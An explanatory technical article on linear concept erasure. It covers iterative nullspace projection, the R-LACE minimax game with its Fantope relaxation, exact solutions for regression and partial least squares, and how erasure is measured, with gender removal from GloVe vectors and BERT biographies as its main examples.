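# Linear concept erasure as a minimax game, a spectral problem or a rate-distortion problem

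## What is linear concept erasure, and what did the first methods leave unsolved?

Concept erasure edits the vectors that a machine-learning model computes so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them, while keeping the vectors useful for other purposes. The attribute, or concept, might be a person's gender or a word's part of speech. Researchers use erasure to keep a hiring tool from relying on gender, to limit what shared medical data reveal, and to test whether a model depends on a concept by deleting it and seeing what changes. Linear concept erasure aims to defeat only linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a vector by a weight and add up the results. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai and Ravfogel, 2026), linear methods offer guarantees only against linear classifiers, while nonlinear methods erase more in practice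 but lack formal guarantees.

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studied how software predicts people's occupations from online biographies, as a recruiting tool might. The paper gives a made-up biography of a nurse, Nancy Lee, and removes the opening sentence, which names her job. A classifier then has to predict "nurse" from the rest, which mentions her degree and her years in weight loss surgery and patient support. BERT, a pretrained language model, can turn that text into a vector of several hundred numbers, and a simple classifier can predict the occupation from the vector. But the vector also reveals Nancy's gender. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) recovered the gender of the person described with 99.84% accuracy from BERT vectors of such biographies.

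Deleting explicit gender words from a text does not remove all the information about gender. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles, classifiers still identified gender with 65.5% accuracy from word counts and 68.2% with a recurrent neural network, on a sample where guessing gives 50%. Words such as "husband" and "women" still indicated gender. This is the motivation for editing the vector instead of the text.

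### Terms and notation

The *representation* x is the vector of D coordinates that the model computes for a word, text or image. X denotes the representation as a random variable, Z the concept to erase and Y the task information to keep, here the occupation. A *probe* is a classifier trained on representations to test whether Z can be predicted from them. A linear probe for a two-valued concept picks a class by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a constant. An *eraser* is a function r that maps each x to an edited vector r(x), usually with the same number of coordinates, and leaves the model unchanged.

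Most early erasers are *orthogonal projections*. If w has length 1, then w·x measures how far x extends along w, and subtracting that part gives Px = x − (w·x)w, where P = I − wwᵀ. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), w·x is 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along w. A probe with weight vector w gives the same output for every projected input. To delete K directions, we stack K perpendicular unit vectors as the rows of a matrix W and set P = I − WᵀW. The removed subspace is the K-dimensional subspace that P sends to zero. The *rank* of P, the number of independent directions that survive, is D − K. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of the surviving subspace. An *oblique projection* also deletes K dimensions, but it moves points at a slant to the surviving subspace instead of perpendicular to it.

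The *cross-covariance matrix* Σ_XZ has Cov(X_i, Z_j) in row i and column j, which measures how coordinate i of the representation varies with coordinate j of the concept. For a two-valued concept coded as 0 and 1, the matrix is a single column of D numbers, parallel to the line joining the average vectors of the two groups.

### Two demands that conflict

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, aimed to reduce the gender bias in word vectors while keeping the vectors useful. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, stated these goals more precisely. No linear classifier should predict z from r(x) more accurately than a rule that knows only how common each label is, and r(x) should work about as well as x on a later task. Later work tightened the first goal into *linear guardedness*, which requires that no linear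 predictor do better than the best constant predictor, whatever the convex loss. Either goal is trivial alone, since mapping every vector to zero hides the concept completely and leaving the vectors unchanged preserves everything.

Linear erasure causes problems when the concept shares directions with information worth keeping. Let unit vectors u and v represent the task and the concept, with cosine ρ between them. Removing v by orthogonal projection leaves u with 1 − ρ² of its squared length, or 64% at ρ = 0.6. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses this calculation to show how shared geometry limits such edits. An oblique projection can leave u unchanged, but it must then stretch some other vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and grows without limit as the angle between u and v approaches zero.

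Erasing a concept also conflicts statistically with preserving a task associated with it, and no choice of projection removes this conflict. If most nurses in the data are women, a vector that reveals "nurse" is evidence about gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this for a binary task and a binary concept that are associated. If an eraser preserves any linear signal about the task, linear probes can still detect the concept in the whole population or within at least one task class.

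### The two recurring datasets

GloVe is a collection of word vectors derived from how often words occur near one another. The version used here has 300 numbers per word. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured how far each of the 150,000 most common words lies along the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". The 7,500 words furthest towards "he" became the male-biased class, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" became the female-biased class, and 7,500 neutral words formed a third. The 2022 paper on adversarial erasure dropped the neutral words and split the other 15,000 into 7,350 for training, 3,150 for development and 4,500 for testing. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) used the same two classes. Because a linear formula produced the labels, a linear probe has an accuracy at or near 100% before erasure. Success on GloVe is therefore weaker evidence that a method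 will work on concepts a model encodes less neatly.

The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched it for lines in which a name is followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The median length is 72 tokens. They inferred gender from the pronouns, so the label has only two values and describes the subject of the biography, who may not have written it. Some pages had disappeared from the web by the time Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) downloaded them, so their copy has 393,423 biographies.

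### How to measure erasure and damage

The basic test of erasure is to train a new probe on the erased vectors and compare its accuracy with the *majority rate*, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The majority rate is 50% for the two GloVe classes and 53.52% for gender in the biographies. The probe must be new because a classifier used during erasure can do poorly even when the information is still recoverable. Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) also trained BERT against an adversary, a gender classifier whose accuracy was penalized during training. The adversary's accuracy ended below 55%, but new probes then recovered gender with at least 98% accuracy.

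Accuracy can mislead in another way, because it ignores how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the *description length* of the labels instead. Imagine a sender who must transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the vectors. In the online version of the code, the two proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits a small opening block of t labels without any model, at a cost of t·log₂ C bits for C classes.
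2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses that probe to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat the training and the compression on ever larger blocks until all labels have gone across.

The total is short if a probe can learn the concept from a little data. A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. In one of Voita and Titov's comparisons, a probe scored 93.7% on genuine part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on tags they had assigned to words at random, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encoded the random tags better. The online code needed 173 kilobits for the genuine tags and 302 for the random ones. A longer description of the concept indicates better erasure.

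*Accuracy on a kept task*, usually occupation, is the most direct measure of what survives. For fairness the usual figure is the *TPR gap*. The true positive rate for group z and occupation y is the share of people in that group and occupation whom the classifier assigns correctly:

TPR(z, y) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, Y = y)

where Ŷ is the prediction. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates. One classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set and only 11.6% of those it got right, so using it to find candidates would have deepened the imbalance. To get one number for all 28 occupations, researchers square the gaps, average them and take the root. A smaller gap does not prove erasure, though. The adversarially trained BERT models had somewhat smaller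 gaps than the ordinary one while gender remained almost perfectly recoverable.

*Word-similarity scores* test whether word vectors still reflect meaning. They correlate the cosines between word vectors with human similarity ratings for the same pairs of words, taken from collections such as SimLex-999. They measure damage only roughly, since they sometimes rise after an erasure that can only have lost information.

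The last measure, the *mean squared distance moved*, is the average squared length of the edit, E‖r(X) − X‖², and doesn't depend on any task. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) made it the quantity to minimise. For an orthogonal projection that deletes one unit direction w, it equals the average of (w·X)², so it is large when the data spread widely along w.

### From a hand-picked direction to iterative projection

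Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for gender in the differences between the vectors of ten word pairs, such as "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man". They took the top principal component of these differences, which is the direction that accounts for most of their variation, and removed it from the vector of every word that ought to be gender-neutral. They also adjusted the vectors of paired words so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both words in a pair.

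The method works perfectly when judged only by words' positions along the gender direction. But in *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the most biased words after this treatment, and it identified the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before it. "Nurse" had moved away from the explicitly female words but was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A linear probe's accuracy also changed little when Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) deleted up to ten principal components.

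Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) let the data choose the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, runs as follows for a two-valued concept:

1. Start with P = I, which changes nothing.
2. Train a linear probe to predict Z from the projected vectors Px, and call its weight vector w.
3. Delete that direction by replacing P with P − wwᵀ/(wᵀw).
4. Return to step 2, and stop when a new probe does no better than the majority rate or after a fixed number of rounds.
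5. Use r(x) = Px as the eraser. If a trained network is to keep using the vectors, retrain its last layer on them.

The update in step 3 yields an orthogonal projection because each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones, at least when the loss is convex and gradient training starts from zero. The published code recomputes P from all the deleted directions together to avoid accumulating rounding errors. A single round changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along w, so two equally "male" words stay as far apart as they were.

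On GloVe embeddings, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time, but INLP is designed to defeat only linear probes. Removing the directions INLP learned worked better than removing hand-picked ones. A linear probe's accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after deleting ten differences between gendered word pairs.

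INLP left the problem of efficiency unsolved, since it may need many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used 35 for GloVe and trained 300 probes for the BERT biographies. INLP needs repeated rounds because of step 3. A probe's weight vector separates the groups well, but it is generally not parallel to the line between their averages. The averages therefore still differ after the deletion, and the next probe uses that difference. Fewer rounds may be enough, since *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports comparable protection on GloVe from a single well-chosen projection.

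Every round also deletes a dimension, along with whatever else that dimension carried. Thirty-five rounds remove 35 of GloVe's 300 dimensions. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection also shortens the vectors, which shrink towards zero if the rounds continue. On the BERT biographies, the combined TPR gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but occupation accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. With plain word counts in place of BERT, however, occupation accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%. On GloVe, the SimLex-999 correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489, a result that *Null It Out* (2020), the paper that introduced INLP, called surprising and could not fully explain.

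A controlled experiment in the same paper links the loss of accuracy to the association between concept and task. The task was to predict the sentiment of tweets, and the concept was whether the author wrote African American or Standard American English. When the two dialects were equally common in happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered accuracy by one point, from 0.76 to 0.75. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67, while the TPR gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from recognising the dialect rather than the sentiment. The rest reflects an unintended loss of information about sentiment, which INLP does nothing to limit beyond using an orthogonal projection in each round.

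Three later approaches replace the loop with a single optimisation problem. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) treats the task as a game in which one player chooses a projection that removes K dimensions and the other trains the best linear probe on what is left. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) applies a singular value decomposition to Σ_XZ and deletes the directions of X that covary most with Z. FaRM and KRaM train an eraser to maximise a coding rate, an estimate of the bits per vector needed to store a set of vectors to a fixed precision.

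## How can erasure be posed as a game, and when can the game be solved exactly?

INLP picks each direction by how well it predicts the concept before deletion. Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) instead looked for the projection after which even the best linear predictor of the concept does badly. They posed this as a game between two players with opposite aims, and for two kinds of predictor the game has an exact solution that takes a few lines of algebra.

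### The rules of the game

Take N examples with representations x₁, …, x_N and concept values z₁, …, z_N. The game has two moves:

1. The erasing player, or eraser for short, picks an orthogonal projection P = I − WᵀW that removes K dimensions.
2. The predictor sees P and picks a weight vector θ for predicting each zₙ from the projected vector Pxₙ.

The predictor wants a small total loss and the eraser wants a large one. The eraser therefore solves

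max over P of [ min over θ of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, g(θᵀPxₙ)) ]

where ℓ measures the error of a prediction and g turns the weighted sum θᵀPxₙ into a prediction. The choice of ℓ and g determines what kind of predictor the eraser faces. Squared error, with g leaving the sum unchanged, gives linear regression. A logistic g with the matching loss gives logistic regression, for which Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact solution and used a numerical method.

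The game fixes K, the number of dimensions erased, in advance because the eraser could otherwise win by deleting everything. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest K that maximizes the loss, since erasing more dimensions removes information without raising the loss further.

The eraser also cannot raise the loss above that of a predictor that ignores the representation, because whatever P is, the predictor can set θ = 0 and make the same prediction for every example. If the loss reaches this ceiling, the representation is useless to the kind of predictor used in the game.

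### Why the eraser should move first

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other then responds, so the first player has to choose the move with the best worst case. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same framework for learning representations in general.

This order matches how people use erasure. Someone fixes the eraser and releases the edited vectors, and anyone who wants to recover the concept can then train a probe on them. A good eraser therefore has to work even against a probe designed with full knowledge of the edit.

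In the first published version of the paper, the predictor chose θ before the eraser chose P. A corrected version puts the eraser first. The reversed order favours the eraser, because moving second can only help a player. Whatever θ the predictor chooses, the eraser can remove that direction, so that Pθ = 0 and every prediction is the same. No θ can therefore guarantee a lower loss than θ = 0, which makes θ = 0 an optimal first move for the predictor. All projections do equally well against θ = 0, so a solution to the reversed game can include any projection, even one that leaves the concept perfectly readable to a new probe.

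### The exact solution for linear regression

We subtract the averages from the representations and the concept values, so that both have mean zero. X also denotes the matrix whose rows are the N representations, and z is the vector of the N concept values. The loss is then ‖z − XPθ‖², the sum of the squared errors.

The solution depends on the vector Xᵀz. Each of its D entries is N times the covariance between one coordinate of the representation and the concept, so Xᵀz points in the same direction as the single column of Σ_XZ. The eraser's best move is to delete this one direction:

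P = I − vvᵀ/(vᵀv), with v = Xᵀz

The proof shows that the eraser can't push the loss above ‖z‖², and then that this P reaches it.

For any P, the predictor can choose θ = 0 and get a loss of ‖z‖², so the value of the game is at most ‖z‖².

**Lower bound.** Let the eraser delete v = Xᵀz. Expanding the square gives

‖z − XPθ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2zᵀXPθ + ‖XPθ‖²

The middle term contains zᵀXP, the transpose of PXᵀz. P sends Xᵀz to zero, so the middle term vanishes and the loss becomes ‖z‖² + ‖XPθ‖². The minimum loss is ‖z‖², which θ = 0 attains.

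The two bounds agree, so the value of the game is ‖z‖², which is N times the variance of the concept. Linear regression relies entirely on covariance between the inputs and the target. Once that covariance is gone, any weights that change the predictions add error.

No other single direction works. Suppose that part of Xᵀz survives the projection, so that PXᵀz isn't zero. The predictor can set θ = t·PXᵀz for a small positive number t, and its loss becomes

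‖z‖² − 2t‖PXᵀz‖² + t²‖XPXᵀz‖²

For small enough t, the second term outweighs the third, and the loss falls below ‖z‖². So when K = 1, the eraser wins only by removing the covariance direction, Xᵀz. When K is larger, the eraser wins whenever the removed subspace contains Xᵀz, and removing the additional dimensions has no benefit.

### Why iterative projection misses this direction

INLP deletes the direction of a regression probe's weight vector, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ corrects for the coordinates' variances and correlations. This improves the predictions but usually turns the weight vector away from Xᵀz. The two directions coincide only when Xᵀz is an eigenvector of XᵀX, meaning that multiplying it by XᵀX only rescales it. This happens, for instance, if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that INLP eventually makes regression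 impossible but doesn't find the smallest set of directions whose removal would do so.

An example with two coordinates, which *LEACE* uses to compare kinds of projection, makes the difference visible. Let X₁ and Z be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. There are four equally likely cases:

| Z | Original vector | After deleting (−1, 1) | After deleting (0, 1) |
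| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) |

Least squares gives the weights (−1, 1) because X₂ − X₁ equals Z. X₁ contains no information about Z by itself, but it gets a large weight because subtracting it from X₂ leaves only Z.

INLP deletes the direction (−1, 1) and replaces both coordinates with their average, X₁ + Z/2, which still covaries with Z. A probe that answers +1 when the average exceeds 1, and −1 otherwise, is right in three of the four cases (75%). A new regression has a mean squared error of 0.8, compared with 1 for a predictor that ignores the vectors. INLP therefore needs a second round. The remaining points all lie on the line along (1, 1), so the second round deletes that direction and leaves only zeros, destroying X₁ even though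 it was independent of the concept.

The first coordinate has covariance 0 with Z and the second has covariance 1, so the solution of the game is to delete the direction (0, 1). This leaves (X₁, 0) and removes Z in one step. Even a nonlinear probe can then do no better than guess, but this is special to the example, since the proof covers only linear regression. The points move a mean squared distance of 2, compared with 3 for the two rounds of INLP. *LEACE* shows that an oblique projection can move them even less.

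### The exact solution for partial least squares

Partial least squares is a form of regression that looks for the direction in which the representation covaries most with the target. Unlike ordinary regression, it doesn't correct for the variances of the coordinates. The predictor's score is the squared covariance between its output and the concept, up to a constant. Longer weight vectors would inflate this score, so the game divides it by the squared length of Pθ:

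θᵀPAPθ / ‖Pθ‖², with A = XᵀzzᵀX

This ratio is a Rayleigh quotient. It measures the predictor's success instead of its error, so the predictor now maximises it and the eraser minimises it. Printed versions of the result differ in how they order the eigenvalues and in which player maximises, so it helps to derive the solution from the players' aims.

Any symmetric matrix A has D perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, …, v_D, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. Dividing Pθ by its length gives a unit vector u in the surviving subspace, and the predictor can make u any unit vector there. The eraser thus picks a subspace of dimension D − K, and the predictor picks the unit vector u in it that maximizes uᵀAu.

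The eraser can guarantee a score of at most λ_{K+1} by deleting v₁, …, v_K. Every surviving u is then a combination of the remaining eigenvectors, with coefficients cᵢ whose squares sum to 1. Its score uᵀAu is the sum of λᵢcᵢ² over i > K, which is a weighted average of the remaining eigenvalues and so can't exceed the largest, λ_{K+1}. The predictor reaches that value by choosing v_{K+1}.

The predictor can guarantee a score of at least λ_{K+1}, whichever K dimensions the eraser deletes. The surviving subspace has dimension D − K, and the eigenvectors v₁, …, v_{K+1} span a subspace of dimension K + 1. These dimensions add up to D + 1, which is more than the D dimensions of the whole space, so the two subspaces share at least one direction. The score of that direction is a weighted average of λ₁, …, λ_{K+1}, so it is at least the smallest of them, λ_{K+1}.

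The eraser's best move is therefore to delete the top K eigenvectors, and the value of the game is the next eigenvalue, λ_{K+1}. If K = 1 and the eigenvalues are 5, 2 and 1, the eraser deletes v₁ and the predictor scores 2.

The order of moves changes the value of this game. If the predictor chose θ first, the eraser could turn Pθ towards any direction that isn't perpendicular to θ by deleting the part of θ that points elsewhere. It could bring the score down to 1, the smallest eigenvalue, or arbitrarily close to 1. That low score would again apply only to that θ, and a predictor trained after the projection could do better.

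When the concept is a single number per example, A has one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along Xᵀz. Removing that direction reduces the predictor's score to zero, so regression and partial least squares lead to the same projection. In the two-coordinate example the direction is again (0, 1). SAL, the spectral method, solves the case where the concept has several columns, such as one per occupation. A can then have several nonzero eigenvalues, and K sets how many of the corresponding directions are removed.

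Ravfogel and colleagues also showed that INLP is optimal for partial least squares. In the first round the best predictor is v₁. Deleting v₁ leaves the other eigenvectors and their eigenvalues unchanged, so the second round finds v₂, and after K rounds INLP has removed the same subspace as the exact solution. (Where eigenvalues are tied, several subspaces are equally good.) INLP is suboptimal for regression because a regression probe's weights don't point along the covariance direction, not because it deletes one direction at a time.

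### Two earlier forms of the game

Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019) had already solved a related game exactly in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*. Their first player chooses an encoder, which can be any linear map to fewer coordinates and needn't be a projection. Two linear regressions then predict the task Y and the concept Z from the encoded vectors. The encoder should make the error on Y small while keeping the error on Z above a chosen level. They call the concept's predictor the "adversary", whereas Ravfogel and colleagues use the word for the eraser.

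To solve the problem, Sadeghi and colleagues combined the two errors into one quantity to minimise, (1 − μ)·(error on Y) − μ·(error on Z), where μ is a weight between 0 and 1. This quantity is neither convex nor differentiable as a function of the encoder, so gradient methods have no guarantee of finding the best answer. But for any given encoder, the smallest error of each regression has an exact formula. Suppose that the representation has first been whitened, which means rescaled so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The error on Z is then the variance of Z minus the squared length of whatever part of the covariance vector c_Z lies in the subspace that the encoder keeps. The error on Y depends on c_Y in the same way. Everything therefore depends on the choice of subspace, and the matrix

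B = μ·c_Zc_Zᵀ − (1 − μ)·c_Yc_Yᵀ

determines the best one. The encoder should keep the eigenvectors of B with negative eigenvalues, along which the weighted covariance with the task outweighs the weighted covariance with the concept.

The formula also shows why Ravfogel and colleagues needed to fix K. At μ = 1 the task has no weight, B has no negative eigenvalues, and an encoder that maps every input to zero is optimal. Sadeghi and colleagues prevent this by rewarding accuracy on a specified task, while Ravfogel and colleagues limit how many dimensions the eraser can delete.

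When the encoder is built for a named task Y that is a single number per example, B has at most one negative eigenvalue, and the encoder reduces the whole representation to one coordinate. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the encoder of Sadeghi and colleagues turned 14 features into one. Income accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 85.0% from the raw features. A small neural network's accuracy on gender fell from 85.0% to 67.4%, which is the rate for guessing. This is an excellent result for someone who only wants to predict income, but the encoded data would be of little use for anything else. An orthogonal projection with K = 1 leaves D − 1 dimensions for tasks that haven't been specified. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a general linear map is more expressive than a projection but harder to interpret.

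A second forerunner comes from computational geometry. In *Obstructing Classification via Projection*, Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021) considered points with several two-valued properties, each perfectly separable by a flat boundary. They proved that deleting one direction can make one property inseparable while the others stay separable, provided that every combination of labels occurs in the data and the points have no special alignment.

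Suppose we want to erase gender but preserve whether someone is a nurse. The data must then include both men and women among the nurses and among people in other jobs. Suppose also that a boundary separates nurses from everyone else. Deleting any direction parallel to it leaves each point on its original side. Men and women both occur on each side, so their ranges of signed distance from the boundary overlap, and no threshold on this distance separates them. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used a small group of overlapping points to construct a direction, parallel to the boundary, whose deletion makes the two genders inseparable in the remaining dimensions as well.

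This can fail if one combination, such as male nurses, is missing from the data. Haghighatkhah and colleagues constructed datasets in which no single projection makes the first property inseparable while keeping the others separable. They also left open the question of when a projection can make a property inseparable within every subgroup. For example, gender might be inseparable in the whole dataset but still separable among black people.

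Ending perfect separability is a weak goal, because a single point on the wrong side achieves it and a probe could still be right 99% of the time. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also measured how much the two groups overlap, using the loss of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises points on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. Their eraser removes the direction that maximises the smallest loss the classifier can achieve. Apart from a penalty on large weights, this is the game of Ravfogel and colleagues with K = 1, a different loss and the eraser moving first.

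Haghighatkhah and colleagues proved that the eraser's objective in this game has only one local maximum, so a search that keeps moving uphill can find the best direction. The same holds if the projection must preserve particular boundaries for the other properties. If it only has to keep another property separable by some boundary, the search can get stuck, and they gave an example with nine points in three dimensions that has two local maxima. Even in the easier cases, they offer only a search procedure, whereas regression allows a formula for the best direction.

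## How does R-LACE solve the game for classifiers?

The exact solutions cover regression and partial least squares, but people usually test for a concept like gender with a classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues had no formula for the best projection for logistic regression, so their method, R-LACE, searches for it numerically. Ravfogel later wrote on the forum LessWrong that the project began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, which turned out to be false for classification.

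### Why logistic regression needs a search

Code the concept as 0 or 1, and leave out the probe's constant term to keep the formulas short. A logistic probe turns the weighted sum θᵀPxₙ into a probability

pₙ = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀPxₙ))

and its loss on one example is −log pₙ if zₙ = 1 and −log(1 − pₙ) if zₙ = 0. At the predictor's best θ, the gradient of the total loss is zero:

Pg = 0, with g = Σₙ (pₙ − zₙ)xₙ

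Squared error leads to the same equation (up to a factor of 2) with θᵀPxₙ in place of pₙ. That equation is linear in θ, so we can solve it and write the predictor's smallest loss as an explicit function of P. With logistic loss, θ sits inside an exponential in every pₙ, and the equation has no general solution in closed form. The eraser is left without an explicit function to maximise. (LEACE, the closed-form eraser, reaches the same optimum by an argument that never solves for θ.)

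A separate difficulty is that the allowed projections, the orthogonal projections of a given rank, don't form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members, and many guarantees for gradient methods need a convex set. In two dimensions, diag(1, 0) deletes the second coordinate and diag(0, 1) deletes the first. Their midpoint, diag(½, ½), isn't a projection, because it halves every vector and deletes nothing. A gradient step moves P along a straight line, so it usually produces a matrix that isn't a projection.

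### The Fantope

R-LACE enlarges the set until it is convex. It allows every weighted average of the permitted projections, and this larger set, their convex hull, is the *Fantope*. A matrix P belongs to it if

- P is symmetric,
- every eigenvalue of P lies between 0 and 1, and
- the trace of P, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, equals D − K.

Each eigenvalue is now the fraction of a vector's component in that direction that survives. An eigenvalue of 1 leaves the component intact, 0 removes it, and 0.3 keeps 30% of its length. The trace condition replaces the limit on rank, so the eraser can spread a total of K units of shrinkage over more than K directions.

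Ravfogel and colleagues give the trace as K, which fits I − P, the rank-K matrix that describes the removed directions. Here P always denotes the matrix that multiplies the data, so its trace is D − K. The two conventions are equivalent, because P lies in the Fantope with trace D − K exactly when I − P lies in the one with trace K.

For D = 2 and K = 1 we can draw the whole set. Every symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with trace 1 has the form

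P = [ ½ + a, b ; b, ½ − a ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are ½ ± √(a² + b²), and they lie between 0 and 1 exactly when a² + b² ≤ ¼. The Fantope is therefore a disc of radius ½ in the (a, b) plane. The true projections form the circle at its edge, and diag(½, ½) is the centre. The original game restricts the eraser to the circle, while the relaxed game lets it cross the interior.

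In higher dimensions, too, the true projections are the *extreme points* of the Fantope, the members that don't lie between two others. *Radial Marchenko-Pastur laws* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two eigenvalues of P are strictly between 0 and 1. Raising one slightly and lowering the other by the same amount gives another member of the set, and so does the opposite change. P lies halfway between these two matrices, so it isn't an extreme point. P can't have exactly one fractional eigenvalue, because its eigenvalues add up to a whole number. Every extreme point therefore has only zeros and ones as eigenvalues, which makes it an orthogonal projection.

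The Fantope used in R-LACE comes from statistics. Vu, Cho and colleagues used it in *Fantope Projection and Selection* to find the few directions along which data vary most, with a penalty that favours directions involving few coordinates. Without the penalty, their objective is linear in the matrix. A linear function on a convex set like this one reaches its maximum at an extreme point, so the relaxation doesn't change the optimal value. The loss in R-LACE isn't linear in P, so determining how the relaxation affects its optimal value requires a separate argument.

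### The training loop

R-LACE alternates between the two players:

1. Start with a random weight vector θ and a random matrix P.
2. Hold P fixed and take several gradient steps that lower the loss. Each step replaces θ by θ − α·Pg, where α is the learning rate.
3. Hold θ fixed and take several gradient steps that raise the loss. The gradient with respect to P is the matrix θgᵀ, so each step first replaces P by P + α·θgᵀ. This matrix is usually not symmetric, so the algorithm averages it with its transpose. It then moves the result to the nearest point of the Fantope.
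4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Along the way, freeze P, train a new probe to convergence, and measure its loss on development data.
5. Keep the P against which the new probe had the highest loss, and round it to a true projection. To do this, stack the D − K unit eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the rows of a matrix V and set P = VᵀV.

After symmetrising, the change to P in step 3 has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, proportional to θ·g + ‖θ‖‖g‖ and θ·g − ‖θ‖‖g‖. The first can't be negative and the second can't be positive, so before the projection back onto the Fantope, each step can strengthen at most one direction and weaken at most one other. The final subspace results from many of these small adjustments.

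Step 4 is necessary because the loss in the training loop doesn't reliably show how well P removes the concept. The probe in the loop has had only a few steps to adapt to the latest P, so its loss may be high only because it hasn't finished adapting. Ravfogel and colleagues saw that the objective didn't converge smoothly, but in all their experiments some P along the way reduced a newly trained probe's accuracy to the majority rate, and they stopped training there. For gender, it was enough to delete one dimension.

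For the biographies, they first used principal component analysis to reduce the BERT vectors from 768 coordinates to 300. The algorithm computes an eigendecomposition each time it returns P to the Fantope, and the computation required grows roughly as D³, so the reduction makes each decomposition take about 17 times less computation. They trained on 255,710 biographies, chose settings on 39,369 and tested on 98,344. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with batches of 256, a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks the parameters a little at every step. They tried values of K from 1 to 50 for the pretrained BERT and from 1 to 100 for a BERT trained further to predict occupations. On GloVe, they ran the method from five random starting points.

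### Returning to the Fantope after a step

The nearest point of the Fantope has a simple form, which Vu and colleagues give. Here "nearest" means that the sum of the squared differences between matrix entries is as small as possible. The eigenvectors stay the same, and only the eigenvalues change:

new eigenvalue = min(max(γᵢ − τ, 0), 1)

Here γᵢ is the old eigenvalue, and τ is a shift applied to every eigenvalue. The algorithm sets shifted values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. It chooses τ so that the new eigenvalues add up to D − K.

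Take D = 4 and K = 1, so that the trace must be 3. Suppose a gradient step has left eigenvalues of 1.30, 1.10, 0.90 and 0.20. The correct shift is 0.05:

| Eigenvalue after the gradient step | After subtracting 0.05 | After clipping to [0, 1] | If we round at this point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
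| Sum: 3.50 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3 |

The algorithm finds τ by bisection. The sum of the clipped eigenvalues never rises as τ grows, so the right τ lies between a value that makes the sum too large and one that makes it too small. *Dimensionality Reduction for Binary Data through the Projection of Natural Parameters* (2015) gives a lower and an upper starting value that always work. The lower one is the smallest eigenvalue minus the required trace divided by D, here 0.20 − 3/4 = −0.55. With this shift every new eigenvalue is at least 0.75, so the four add up to at least 3. The upper one is the largest eigenvalue, 1.30, which makes every new eigenvalue zero.

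The midpoint of these two values, 0.375, gives a sum of 2.175, which is too small, so τ must be lower. The next midpoint, −0.0875, gives 3.275, which is too large. After twenty halvings the interval is less than two millionths wide. This search adds almost nothing to the computing time of the eigendecomposition.

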